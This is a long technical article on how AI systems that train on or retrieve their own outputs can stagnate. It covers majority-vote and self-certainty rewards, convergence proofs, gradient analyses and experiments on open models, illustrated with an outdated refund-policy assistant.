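# Knowledge Stagnation in AI Systems That Learn From Their Own Feedback

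## What a feedback loop is and what it means for knowledge to stagnate

An AI system's knowledge stagnates when the system keeps running and updating but learns nothing new, and responds less and less to new questions or changed facts. This can happen in a feedback loop, where a system's earlier output affects its later output. Developers deliberately build such loops into many systems. They train language models on the models' own scored answers because human-labelled data is scarce and expensive, and they give assistants a record of past tasks so that the assistants can reuse earlier work.

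Suppose a company's customer-support assistant learned that customers may return goods for a refund within 30 days, but the company has since cut the window to 14 days. The assistant still answers "30 days" most of the time, and its answers end up in logs and help pages and shape what customers expect. Whether the assistant ever learns the 14-day limit depends on what happens to those answers next.

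### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A sampling procedure draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities from the longer text, so its output becomes part of its input even within a single answer.

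To a language model, a question is text to continue. The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its words. Many continuations can lead to the same final answer, so the probability of "30 days" is the sum of the probabilities of all the continuations that lead to it. Suppose that for the refund question this comes to 0.9 for 30 days and 0.1 for 14 days. These probabilities depend only on the input text and the model's weights, which are the numerical settings that training produces. A prompt changes only the text and, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, leaves the weights unchanged.

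Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible answers. An even split between 30 and 14 days has an entropy of 1 bit, the 0.9/0.1 split has about 0.47 bits, and a model that always gives the same answer has zero. Entropy doesn't measure whether the answers are true, so a model that always answered "14 days" would have zero entropy, just like one that always answered "30 days".

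Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each independent sample is correct with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.1 for the correct 14 days, pass@1 is 0.10, pass@10 is 0.65 and pass@50 is above 0.99, so the model rarely gives the correct answer on one try but almost always produces it within 50. If further training pushed p down to 0.001, pass@50 would fall to about 0.05. Pass@k at large k therefore shows whether a model can still produce the correct answer, except on multiple-choice questions. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a study of training without human labels, notes that pass@k approaches 1 on such questions when k is large enough. Even blind guessing among four options has a pass@10 of 0.94.

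### Four routes by which earlier output returns

*NOVA* (Avestimehr, 2026), a theoretical treatment of machine discovery, describes the loop as "generate, verify, accumulate, retrain". Real systems differ mostly in where the accumulation happens, which can be in the model's weights, in a private store of records, on the web, or in users' minds.

The training route changes the weights. *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that uses the model's confidence as the only reward. For each question, the model samples a group of answers, seven in the paper's main setting. Each answer is scored by its "self-certainty", the average divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's next-word distribution, so a more peaked distribution earns a higher score. Training then adjusts the weights to make answers that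 score above the group's average more probable, and the updated model samples the next group. A common alternative is the majority-vote reward, which goes to every sampled answer that matches the most common one in the model's own samples. For the refund assistant, the most common answer is nearly always 30 days, so each round makes that answer even more probable. Training that raises the probability of answers that are already likely is called sharpening.

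A loop through the weights can strengthen a habit of wording that has nothing to do with facts. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit in ChatGPT to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The reward happened to favour metaphors about goblins and similar creatures, so these became more frequent in the model's samples. Some of those samples then served as training data, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI found that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but it did not measure accuracy.

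The memory route does not change the model's weights. Agent memory consists of records of past tasks that a system stores and later retrieves. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle. When a task arrives, the system retrieves the records of the most similar past tasks and puts them into the model's input as worked examples. The model produces a result, and a rule decides whether to store the new task and its result. Xiong, Lin and colleagues found that when a new task closely matched a stored one, the new output often closely matched the stored output. If the assistant closed a refund ticket under the 30-day rule, for example, that record can shape its answer to the next similar ticket, which may then be stored too. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) uses the term "frozen novice" for the underlying problem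 that every session starts from the same weights, however many experiences are stored.

Adding the correct figure to the store does not necessarily break this cycle. *TEPA* (2026), which proposes a way to revoke old memories, describes stores that only append, so the old and new values both stay active and can both reach the model's input. Records can also mislead when they are applied too broadly. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agent memory, includes among its illustrative risks an assistant that remembers full refunds for lost parcels and extends them to customers who signed for their goods.

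In the retrieval route, the assistant searches web pages or company documents before it answers. Suppose a model drafts a help article that mentions 30 days, someone publishes it without review, and a search engine indexes it. When a later search returns the article, the assistant repeats its old answer and cites the article as a source. *When AI summaries become your sources* (2026), a personal blog post about company knowledge bases, describes this pattern but does not measure how common it is. Unlike a private memory store, the web mixes the output of many models with human writing, and often nothing on the page distinguishes the two.

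In the user route, customers who have read "30 days" come to expect it. They phrase later questions around it, rate an answer of "14 days" lower, and repeat the figure to others. If the company then trains the next version on those conversations and ratings, the old answer appears in the training data as if it were independent human evidence.

### Telling an internal signal from an external one

Each route can include a verifier, which is anything that accepts, rejects or scores an answer. A verifier's signal is external validation if it could have come out differently had the world been different and the model the same. Otherwise, it is internal feedback, computed only from the model's own outputs or confidence. In the refund case, the test is whether the signal could change if the company's policy were different but the model and its answer stayed the same.

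| Signal | Effect of changing the policy while the model stays the same | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Model confidence | None | Internal |
| Majority vote among the model's samples | None, apart from sampling luck | Internal |
| Second copy of the model as judge | None, unless the judge receives outside material | Internal |
| User ratings | Some ratings change | Mixed |
| Unit tests | The result changes if the software or the expected value follows the policy | External, for what the software does |
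| Dated policy document | The current edition has a different figure | External, as of its date |

Other authors draw nearly the same line in other words. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of self-correction in small models, uses "intrinsic" for feedback that rests solely on the model's current knowledge and "extrinsic" for feedback from outside sources, tools or metrics. He and colleagues likewise separate intrinsic from external rewards, but they count a model's check of its own solutions as external. Their reason is that checking is often much easier than solving, as in a puzzle where one must combine given numbers to reach a target. That may well make the judge more accurate. It does not bring in any information about the world, however, and a copy of the refund assistant has the same 30 days in its weights as the original. On the test above its verdict is internal. (Arithmetic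 puts some strain on the test, because no change in the world would alter a sum. There one has to ask whether the verdict passes through anything besides the model, such as a calculator.)

User ratings are a mixed case because they can have different causes. One customer gives a low rating because the shop, following its actual policy, refused a return on day 20. Another customer, who only reads the answer, gives the same number of stars based on its politeness or on whether it matches an expectation that the assistant itself created last month.

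A signal can be external for one fact and useless for another. For example, a unit test, which is a small program that runs a piece of software and compares the result with an expected one, might check that a company's returns page accepts a request on day 20. The test detects real faults in the page, but if the company cuts the return window to 14 days, the test keeps passing until someone changes the page or the expected result. Whether a signal is internal or external therefore has to be judged for each fact separately. The date on a policy document matters for the same reason, since last year's edition is evidence about last year's policy.

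An external signal still has to change the system. *Feedback Friction* (2025), a study of how models use correct outside feedback, cites earlier findings that models may have difficulty incorporating information that contradicts what they have learned. The amount of outside data also matters. The grounding share is the fraction of each update that comes from data outside the loop. If the company retrains its assistant on 100 dialogues, five of them from staff who worked with the current policy, the grounding share is 0.05.

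### Narrower, less accurate and out of date

Narrowing occurs when a system's outputs concentrate on fewer distinct answers, methods or styles. It can happen without any loss of accuracy. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and sharpening raises that to 100%, its entropy on the question falls to zero while its accuracy rises, and nothing it has learned is out of date.

Accuracy can also fall without a clear drop in measured variety. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a loop called R-Zero, in which one model poses questions, another answers them, and the most frequent answer counts as correct. They trained a model of 4 billion parameters for 15 rounds on mathematics problems. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at round 4 and had declined by round 15. Over the same rounds, the model's entropy and two measures of textual variety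 fluctuated without signalling the decline. This result comes from one model on one dataset, so it cannot show that entropy is a poor warning sign in general.

Knowledge goes out of date without any change in the model. On the day the company cuts the refund window, the assistant's distribution is still 0.9 and 0.1, so its entropy is the same. Its score on a test the company wrote last month is also the same, even though "30 days" is now wrong. The drop in accuracy appears only when the answer key is current, so outdated knowledge needs separate measurement. An outdated system may even become more varied, since an assistant whose store holds both the old and new figures can alternate between them.

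A memory store can also produce errors because its information is too recent. *StaleBench* (2026) tests memory stores built from a stream of statements about people's careers. When the model GLM-4.6 wrote the store, it added facts from its own training. About a quarter of the top-ranked memories named a year after 2020, and one recorded a cyclist's later team, which the stream had never mentioned. Answers from this store were correct 61% of the time, compared with 83% for a store written by a smaller model. Only about 3% of the answers gave the outdated value, while about 37% gave neither the outdated nor the current one. Few of the errors were therefore due to staleness, and they came partly from information too recent for the question.

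### Stagnation, model collapse and mode collapse

Stagnation requires that a system keep updating while it stops gaining knowledge, so it differs from all of these outcomes. Wang and colleagues use a measure that comes close to capturing this. They fit a small language model to the text of one round and calculate how much worse it predicts the text of the next. The measure is C_t = ℓ(D_t) − ℓ(D_{t−1}), where D_t is the data of round t and ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token under the small model. In their run, C_t reached zero at round 3 and stayed close to zero through twelve more rounds of training.

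C_t can be zero even when a round contains new content. When the small model fits the earlier round exactly, C_t equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rounds (a measure of how far one distribution lies from another) plus the change in entropy. If the new round's text is less varied overall, the fall in entropy can cancel the divergence. C_t also doesn't directly measure how responsive a system is to new questions or changed facts. For a system that learns through its weights, that responsiveness depends on plasticity, the capacity to learn a new task from further training. For a system with fixed weights, it depends on whether a new record or document changes the answer.

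Model collapse is the degradation that occurs when successive models are trained on data generated by models. Rare cases tend to disappear first, followed by much of the remaining variety. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from the unreliability of internal feedback because it doesn't require faulty judgement, arguing that it would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself. The refund assistant with fixed weights and a growing memory does not undergo model collapse, because it is not trained, but it can still stagnate.

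Mode collapse is a loss of variety in which a generator comes to produce only a few of the kinds of output it should. Researchers first described it in image generators, but it can also occur in ordinary fine-tuning, when none of the system's output is fed back into it. It is a form of narrowing, and a system with mode collapse may still be able to learn that a fact has changed.

One loop can produce several of these at once. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that select their own training data, lose linguistic diversity, and favour outputs that match their existing errors over the facts. Papers also define the terms differently. He and colleagues use "model collapse" for the point at which reward accuracy drops below 1% in a single training run, with no succession of models. In *The Collapse of GPT*, an article in Communications of the ACM, stagnation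 means slower progress once developers run out of new human text, which researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, expect between 2026 and 2032. The refund assistant could stagnate long before that, even though the 14-day policy is posted on the company's own website.

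## Proofs about models rewarded by their own judgement

Majority-vote training makes the refund assistant's "30 days" more likely with each round. He and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, the model ends up giving only its most common answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that rewards for confidence lower a model's entropy, meaning its outputs become less varied. Neither proof accounts for whether an answer is true or current, so anything the results imply about accuracy depends on which answer the model favoured at the start. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, object that analysing one question at a time omits an essential feature of real training, which updates a single set of weights on many questions at once.

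### The objective and its optimum

Training on rewards, known as reinforcement learning, often includes a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a reference model, since a reward alone can pull the model far from what it learned before. Training then looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the question and y is the model's complete reply. The first term is the average reward r over the model's own samples. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the reference model π_ref, multiplied by β. A larger β penalizes this divergence more strongly.

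To find the optimum, imagine moving a little probability from a text b to a text a. This changes the average reward in proportion to r(a) − r(b). It changes the penalty in proportion to β times the difference between log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] and log[π(b)/π_ref(b)]. At the optimum no such move can help, so the two changes must be equal, which gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each text keeps its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. An answer that has zero probability under the reference model therefore stays at zero, however high its reward would be. Language models seldom give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but in practice a reward does nothing for an answer that never turns up among the samples.

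With a majority-vote reward, r is 1 for every text that ends in the winning answer and 0 for every other text. He and colleagues insert these two values into the optimum. If the winning answer had total probability p before the update, its new probability is

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each update multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). This factor is 2.72 when β = 1 and 1.11 when β = 10, which is a much stronger penalty.

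### Three updates on the refund question

Suppose the refund assistant is now less certain and answers "30 days" 70% of the time, "14 days" 20% of the time and something else 10% of the time. The table shows how these probabilities change over three full updates with β = 1.

| Updates | "30 days" | "14 days" | Other | Entropy (bits) | Pass@10 for "14 days" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 1.16 | 0.89 |
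| 1 | 86.4% | 9.1% | 4.5% | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 94.5% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 97.9% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.17 | 0.13 |

"14 days" stays twice as likely as the other unrewarded answers combined, because the probabilities of all unrewarded answers shrink by the same factor. The three updates narrow the assistant's answers by the same amount whatever the company's current policy is. They raise its accuracy from 70% to 97.9% if the company still allows 30 days, but lower it from 20% to 1.4% if the company has cut the window to 14 days.

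These figures assume that each update reaches its optimum. In real training, each update changes the weights only a little before the model samples and votes again. He and colleagues represent this with η, the fraction of the distance to the optimum that one update covers. With η = 0.1, ten updates raise the probability of the answer "30 days" from 70% to 83.3%, which is less than a single full update achieves.

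The calculation also measures the penalty from the latest model, not the original one. If the reference stayed at the original 70/20/10 split, the optimum would be 86.4% in every round and training would settle there. A smaller β would weaken the penalty and raise that limit, to 99.998% at β = 0.1. He and colleagues used no penalty in their default training runs, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of those runs than to their speed.

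### What the convergence theorem requires

The theorem of He and colleagues extends the calculation to infinitely many updates, one after each vote. If the majority answer never changes and learning is effective, the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 1.

The probability left for all other answers shrinks geometrically, by a roughly constant factor per round. For full updates, the paper gives this factor as e^(−1/β), or 0.37 when β = 1, though this holds only in the limit. In the refund example, the leftover probability falls from 30% to 13.6%, 5.5% and 2.1%, so the successive factors are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.38. With partial steps, the limiting factor is 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)), or about 0.94 when η = 0.1 and β = 1.

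The end state that He and colleagues call deterministic is deterministic only in its final answer. All the texts that lead to "30 days" receive the same reward, so their relative proportions stay the same. In theory, a model that reached its majority answer by two methods equally often would still use both. The theorem therefore predicts that answers narrow, but leaves open whether methods and wording do too.

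The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of a stable majority, and without it does not predict which answer wins. Votes over a few samples are noisy when two answers are close in probability. If a model is split 55 to 45 between two answers and votes with eight samples, the less likely answer wins outright about 26% of the time, and the update then pushes the model towards it. With 1,024 samples, this happens less than 0.1% of the time.

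The paper argues for stability on the grounds that, with enough samples, the vote matches the model's most probable answer, and each update makes that answer more probable. This is convincing for a question in isolation. In a real model, however, updates for other questions also shift the probabilities for this one, and the proof does not rule out that they change which answer is most probable. He and colleagues checked the stability assumption on four mathematics problems, with 1,024 samples per vote and 50 updates each. The majority answer never changed, and its probability rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5%. But each run trained on only one problem, so no other question could interfere.

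The paper defines effective learning in two ways. The main text requires only that the majority answer's probability rise in every round, which is too weak to guarantee the paper's conclusion. If the probability of "30 days" rose by 5 percentage points, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, it would rise forever but never pass 80%. The proof in the appendix requires every update to cover at least a fixed fraction of the distance to its optimum, and the conclusion follows from this stronger condition. If learning stalls, the model can stay at an intermediate level of narrowing.

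### Why rewards for confidence lower entropy

The theorem covers majority votes. For most other internal rewards He and colleagues offer a proof sketch, which relies on more probable texts earning higher rewards. Self-certainty falls outside the sketch, because an improbable text can also pass through sharply peaked word distributions. Zhang and colleagues take a different path and calculate the change in entropy directly. Their starting point is an approximation for a small update:

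ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(a), Δθ_a)

Here θ_a is the adjustable score that the model converts into the probability of option a, and Cov is the covariance over the options, weighted by their probabilities. Entropy therefore falls when the update raises the scores of likely options more than those of unlikely ones.

The result follows almost immediately when the reward is based on token-level entropy. The reward is r = −(1/|y|) Σ H(π(·|x, y_<t)), which is minus the average entropy of the next-token distributions along a text of |y| tokens. Averaged over samples, this is minus the model's entropy, so maximising the reward minimises entropy.

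Self-certainty, in the same notation, is r = (1/|y|) Σ KL(U ‖ π(·|x, y_<t)), where U is the uniform distribution. Zhang and colleagues show that a gradient step to increase r changes each option's score in proportion to π(a) − 1/n, where n is the number of options. Scores therefore rise for options with probability above 1/n and fall for those below it. If the three refund answers were single options, the changes would be proportional to +0.37 for "30 days", −0.13 for "14 days" and −0.23 for the rest. A probability and its logarithm always rise together, so the covariance cannot be negative, and entropy falls unless all the options are equally likely.

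The third reward is the average log-probability of the text itself, r = (1/|y|) log π(y|x). The natural policy gradient, an update rule, changes a text's score in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. Probable texts have high rewards, so the covariance is again positive.

These proofs describe a process somewhat different from ordinary training. The proof for self-certainty differentiates the confidence score itself, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' method the score only determines which samples become more probable. If every answer were a single token, all samples for a question would have the same self-certainty, so none would score above average and the weights would not change. In longer answers, the scores differ from the second token on, so training raises the probability of openings that lead to confident continuations.

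The proof for average log-probability holds only when the texts have similar lengths. Suppose a model gives a one-token answer 60% of the time and otherwise gives a ten-token answer, whose first token has probability 0.4 and whose other tokens are certain. The average log-probability is −0.51 for the short answer and −0.09 for the long one. The rarer answer gets the higher reward, so training first moves the split towards 50/50, and entropy rises before it falls. Entropy still fell steadily under all three rewards in the training runs of Zhang and colleagues, which suggests that such exceptions matter little in practice.

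A more serious assumption, required for self-certainty and average log-probability but not for token-level entropy, is that the model is "tabular". A tabular model has a separate score for every option in every question, so a change made for one question doesn't affect the others. Language models are far from tabular. Wilson and colleagues took a small step in Qwen3-1.7B-Base along one question's gradient, the direction in which training on that question would change the weights. This step changed the question's own output only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another question's gradient did. In a tabular model, the other question's step would not have changed that output at all.

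### How wrong votes can cancel

Some results are hard to explain if training only makes a model more likely to give its initial majority answer to each question. Wilson and colleagues cite TTRL, an earlier majority-vote method, which raised one model's majority-vote accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 66.4% to 85.2%. That accuracy could not have changed if every majority answer had stayed the same. Wilson and colleagues also saw something similar in their own runs, where training on problems with mostly wrong top-scoring samples still corrected the answers to two other problems.

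Wilson and colleagues base their proposed explanation on the batch, the set of questions that training processes together. Training computes a gradient for each question, adds the gradients up and changes the weights once. On the three models tested, a question's own gradient caused between 0.18% and 0.83% of the change in the model's output on that question when the batch held 64 questions. With a batch of eight, the share ranged from 3% on one model to 30% on another. The familiar figure of "under 1 percent" therefore applies to batches of about 64 or more. Smaller batches bring training closer to the single-question case that the theorem describes.

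In a large batch, the effect of wrong votes depends on whether they push in a common direction. Wilson and colleagues compare the majority-vote update with the update that an answer key would have produced from the same samples. They split the difference, which comes only from questions whose majority answer is wrong, into a part along the answer-key update, which changes only the step's length, and a sideways part, which changes its direction. Unrelated errors grow with the square root of the batch size, while the correct signal grows in proportion to the batch size because it has a shared direction. Similarly, a hundred steps in random directions end about ten steps from the start, while a hundred steps in one direction end a hundred steps away.

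Their formula for the sideways part makes this precise. Let R be its size relative to the answer-key update, ε the fraction of the B questions with a wrong majority, and s_e and s_g the typical sizes of an error and of an answer-key gradient. Let ρ_e and ρ_g be the average alignment between pairs of errors and between pairs of answer-key gradients, where zero means no shared direction. Then

R² = ε · (s_e²/s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

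Suppose 10% of the questions have wrong majorities, the two sizes are equal, and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, R is 0.13 for a batch of 256 and 0.02 for a batch of 10,000. If the errors have an average alignment of 0.2, R is 0.31 for the batch of 256 and stays near 0.32 however large the batch is. Wilson and colleagues call aligned errors coherent. In their account, a high error rate does limited harm by itself, and errors persist because they are coherent.

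### Measurements on five models

To test the account, Wilson and colleagues recorded a compressed gradient for every sampled response and recombined the same responses under different rewards. They compared the directions of the resulting updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Even two answer-key updates don't align perfectly when they come from different questions, so their cosine serves as the ceiling. The last column gives the estimated cosine between the majority-vote and answer-key updates in a very large batch, which sampling error can push slightly above 1.

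| Model | Answer key vs answer key | Majority vote vs answer key | Estimate for a very large batch (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

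For all five models, the estimate is compatible with identical directions. But the intervals for the Llama models are wide, and a true cosine of 0.921 would mean an angle of about 23 degrees. The comparison also leaves out questions whose samples are all right or all wrong, because an answer key gives no signal for them. On Qwen3-4B-Base, including those questions left the estimated direction almost unchanged, with a cosine of 0.985, but the sideways part grew from 0.43 to 0.75 of the answer-key update.

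In the same model's first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The majority-vote update still raised the expected share of correct answers on 82% of them, because the rest of the batch had about ten times as much effect on that share as the question's own wrong label.

The controls with deliberately corrupted labels are the most persuasive part of the paper. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Wilson and colleagues reversed about 20% of the correct rewards at random and estimated a cosine of 1.01 with the answer-key direction. When they selected the same share by a common rule, reversing the rewards for the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, the cosine dropped to 0.29. At about 30%, random reversals still gave a cosine near 1, though the estimate was too noisy for a confidence interval. The rule gave −0.13, so the model would have moved slightly away from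 the correct direction.

Confidence rewards fall between these cases. A reward for self-certainty makes confident answers more likely on every question, whether or not they are correct, and this preference is a shared direction. After a correction for response length, the reward's estimated cosine with the answer key was between 0.94 and 0.97 on the Qwen models but only 0.76 and 0.79 on the two Llama models. The argument that errors cancel is therefore much stronger for majority votes than for confidence, even though proofs about sharpening treat the two as closely related.

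### How far the equivalence extends

Wilson and colleagues call the equivalence local because it compares two updates that start from the same weights. Small differences can add up over a whole run. The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once with majority votes and once with an answer key. After 20 steps, majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples on the 500-problem test had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% in the first run and to 84.5% in the second. In another experiment, doubling the batch from 256 to 512 questions did not close the gap, as one would expect if the gap comes from differences that accumulate over time.

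There is some direct evidence that the errors accumulate. Across nine steps, the average cosine between errors at different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the answer-key gradients. The sum of the errors grew slightly but detectably faster than a random walk. In the majority-vote runs of He and colleagues, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings, and a measurement on a run of 26 steps cannot rule out a similar collapse.

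One experiment is evidence that initial majorities can change. Of 66 hard test problems that the original model got wrong by majority vote, 13 (20%) had a correct majority after 20 steps of majority-vote training, compared with the 7% expected from differences between samples alone. The model had not trained on these problems, so the corrections must have come through the shared weights.

The narrowing of the models' answers followed no simple pattern either. In the answer-key run, the share of readable responses that gave the most common answer rose from 38% to 55%, so correct labels also concentrate a model's answers. In the majority-vote run, entropy rose sharply after step 15, but Wilson and colleagues did not analyse why.

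Majority labels from a frozen copy of the original model were correct almost as often as fresh labels, on 33% of questions compared with 35%. But the update they produced had only 63% of the answer-key component, compared with 98% for fresh labels. A system that trains on stored answers therefore behaves quite differently from one that takes a new vote each round.

### An outdated fact that many questions share

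We can only infer which account fits the refund assistant, because the measurements cover only mathematics problems, whose answers do not change. Errors in such problems are often specific to the problem, and a slip in a geometry question has little to do with a slip in a probability question. An outdated refund policy, by contrast, can cause the same error in many different questions. The assistant tells one customer that shoes bought three weeks ago can be returned, tells another that the last day to return a gift bought on 25 December is 24 January, and tells a third that the returns page should say "30 days". All three answers rest on the same old figure, although they look unrelated, and a majority vote rewards the use of that figure each time.

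These errors are probably coherent, in which case a larger batch would not cancel them. The refund questions would behave much like one big question, for which the sharpening calculation is the better guide. Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail where many questions share a misconception, or where training returns to the same questions until their errors add up, but they did not test either case. A fairly simple test would be to collect questions that depend on one changed fact and measure how well their vote errors align.

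A good average across all questions could also hide the problem. If refunds make up 2% of a company's training questions, the overall update may point in almost the same direction as one based on an answer key, yet still make the model more likely to give the wrong answer, "30 days", when a customer asks about returns.

Coherence can also correct outdated answers. If the assistant already answers "14 days" to most phrasings and "30 days" to only a few, the shared weights may carry the new figure over to those few. The outcome then depends on which figure holds the majority across the whole family of questions. If a fact comes up in only one question of a large batch, that question's own wrong vote has little effect on the model's answer. But the other questions, which can improve a model's general skill at algebra, contain no information about how long this company accepts returns.

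## Experiments that train models on their own signals

Training a model on its own signals often initially raises its accuracy on mathematics, where correct answers do not change. Four teams tested this on open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and three of them compared their main runs with the same training using an answer key. Accuracy later fell in most of the longer runs, sometimes below its starting level. All four teams measured accuracy, and some also tracked entropy or answer length. None tested what happens when a fact changes.

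### Early gains without an answer key

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 competition problems with self-certainty as the only reward. The run made one pass through the problems in 58 updates. Two comparison runs used the same problems, one with rewards based on an answer key and one with rewards based on a vote among the model's own samples. The table gives accuracy in percent on grade-school word problems (GSM8K), 500 competition problems (MATH500) and programming tasks (LiveCodeBench). The training problems did not include programming.

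| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

Training on the vote worked almost as well as training on the answer key. Self-certainty trailed by two to three points in mathematics but did much better in programming. In a 7-billion-parameter model, training on either self-certainty or the answer key raised MATH500 accuracy from 63.6% to 75.0%. Models from other developers also improved. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 43.6% to 47.6% on competition problems. OLMo-2-7B, whose training data is public, rose from 30.2% to 37.2%, within 0.2 points of its result with the answer key.

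Internal feedback can also prepare a model for external feedback. Qwen2.5-3B scored 67.2% on MATH500 after one training pass with self-certainty followed by one with the answer key, compared with 64.4% after two passes with the answer key.

Majority voting has produced similarly favourable results. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics, on three sets of problems. Each update used 16 problems with 32 sampled answers each, and the model was tested on recent competition problems outside the training sets. On two of the sets, with 12,000 and 919 problems, training with the majority-vote reward matched the best accuracy achieved by training with an answer key. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached about 75% of the answer-key run's final accuracy. Peak accuracy was roughly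 double that of the original model in all three cases.

### What the first updates improve

A good part of these gains comes from problems the model could already solve but didn't answer properly. In an extreme case, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2% on GSM8K before training, because it responded to chat-style questions with repetitive nonsense, and 71.1% after 58 updates that rewarded self-certainty. A reward for confidence contains no information about arithmetic, so the model presumably had most of that skill from the start.

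Zhang and colleagues separated skill from presentation. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500, they checked whether each answer was correct and whether it appeared in the required box. The model began with 291 correct answers, but 31 of them were in the wrong format. After 20 updates only one correct answer was, so the number that earned credit rose from 260 to 288. The total number of correct answers, in either format, had slipped from 291 to 289. After 40 updates it was down to 261. (The paper's text gives 235 for this last figure, but its own breakdown adds up to 261 correct answers and 235 wrong ones.)

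The advantage of self-certainty in programming may have a similar source. In examples that Zhao and colleagues give, the model trained with an answer key sometimes returned the question's template unfilled, while the model trained on self-certainty described a plan and then wrote a program. Planning first may well help, but a model that returns an empty template scores zero no matter how well it can program.

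A majority vote among the original model's samples is a stricter baseline, because voting discards unreadable answers and evens out occasional mistakes. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model directly on unlabelled test questions, its majority-vote accuracy rose only modestly above the original model's. The training mostly raised the accuracy of a single answer to about that of a majority vote among 32 answers from the original model.

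### The decline after the early gains

Zhang and colleagues continued training for 80 updates on the same 7,500 problems, using self-certainty, token-level entropy and average log-probability as separate rewards. The table gives the MATH500 accuracy, in percent, that they measured with self-certainty as the reward.

| Model | Start | 20 updates | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
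| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

The paper describes a general pattern of gains within about 20 updates followed by decline, but its full results are less uniform. Of the nine runs that pair the first three models with the three rewards, two broke down completely, four ended below their starting accuracy on MATH500, and three ended above it. Qwen3-4B with token-level entropy was still improving at update 60 and finished almost 20 points above its starting accuracy.

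Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively", which often introduce a check or a new approach. Losing some of these words helps at first. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct value of a product of sines, 9/256, but kept checking until it ran out of space and never gave a final answer. After 40 updates on token-level entropy, it simply gave the answer. After 80 updates, it worked through a polynomial problem without any checks and added 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x to get −5x instead of −13x.

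This narrowing of method plausibly explains some of the lost accuracy, but it can't explain all of it. When Qwen3-4B was trained with self-certainty as the reward, the frequency of these words in its answers hardly changed after update 20, yet accuracy fell by another five points.

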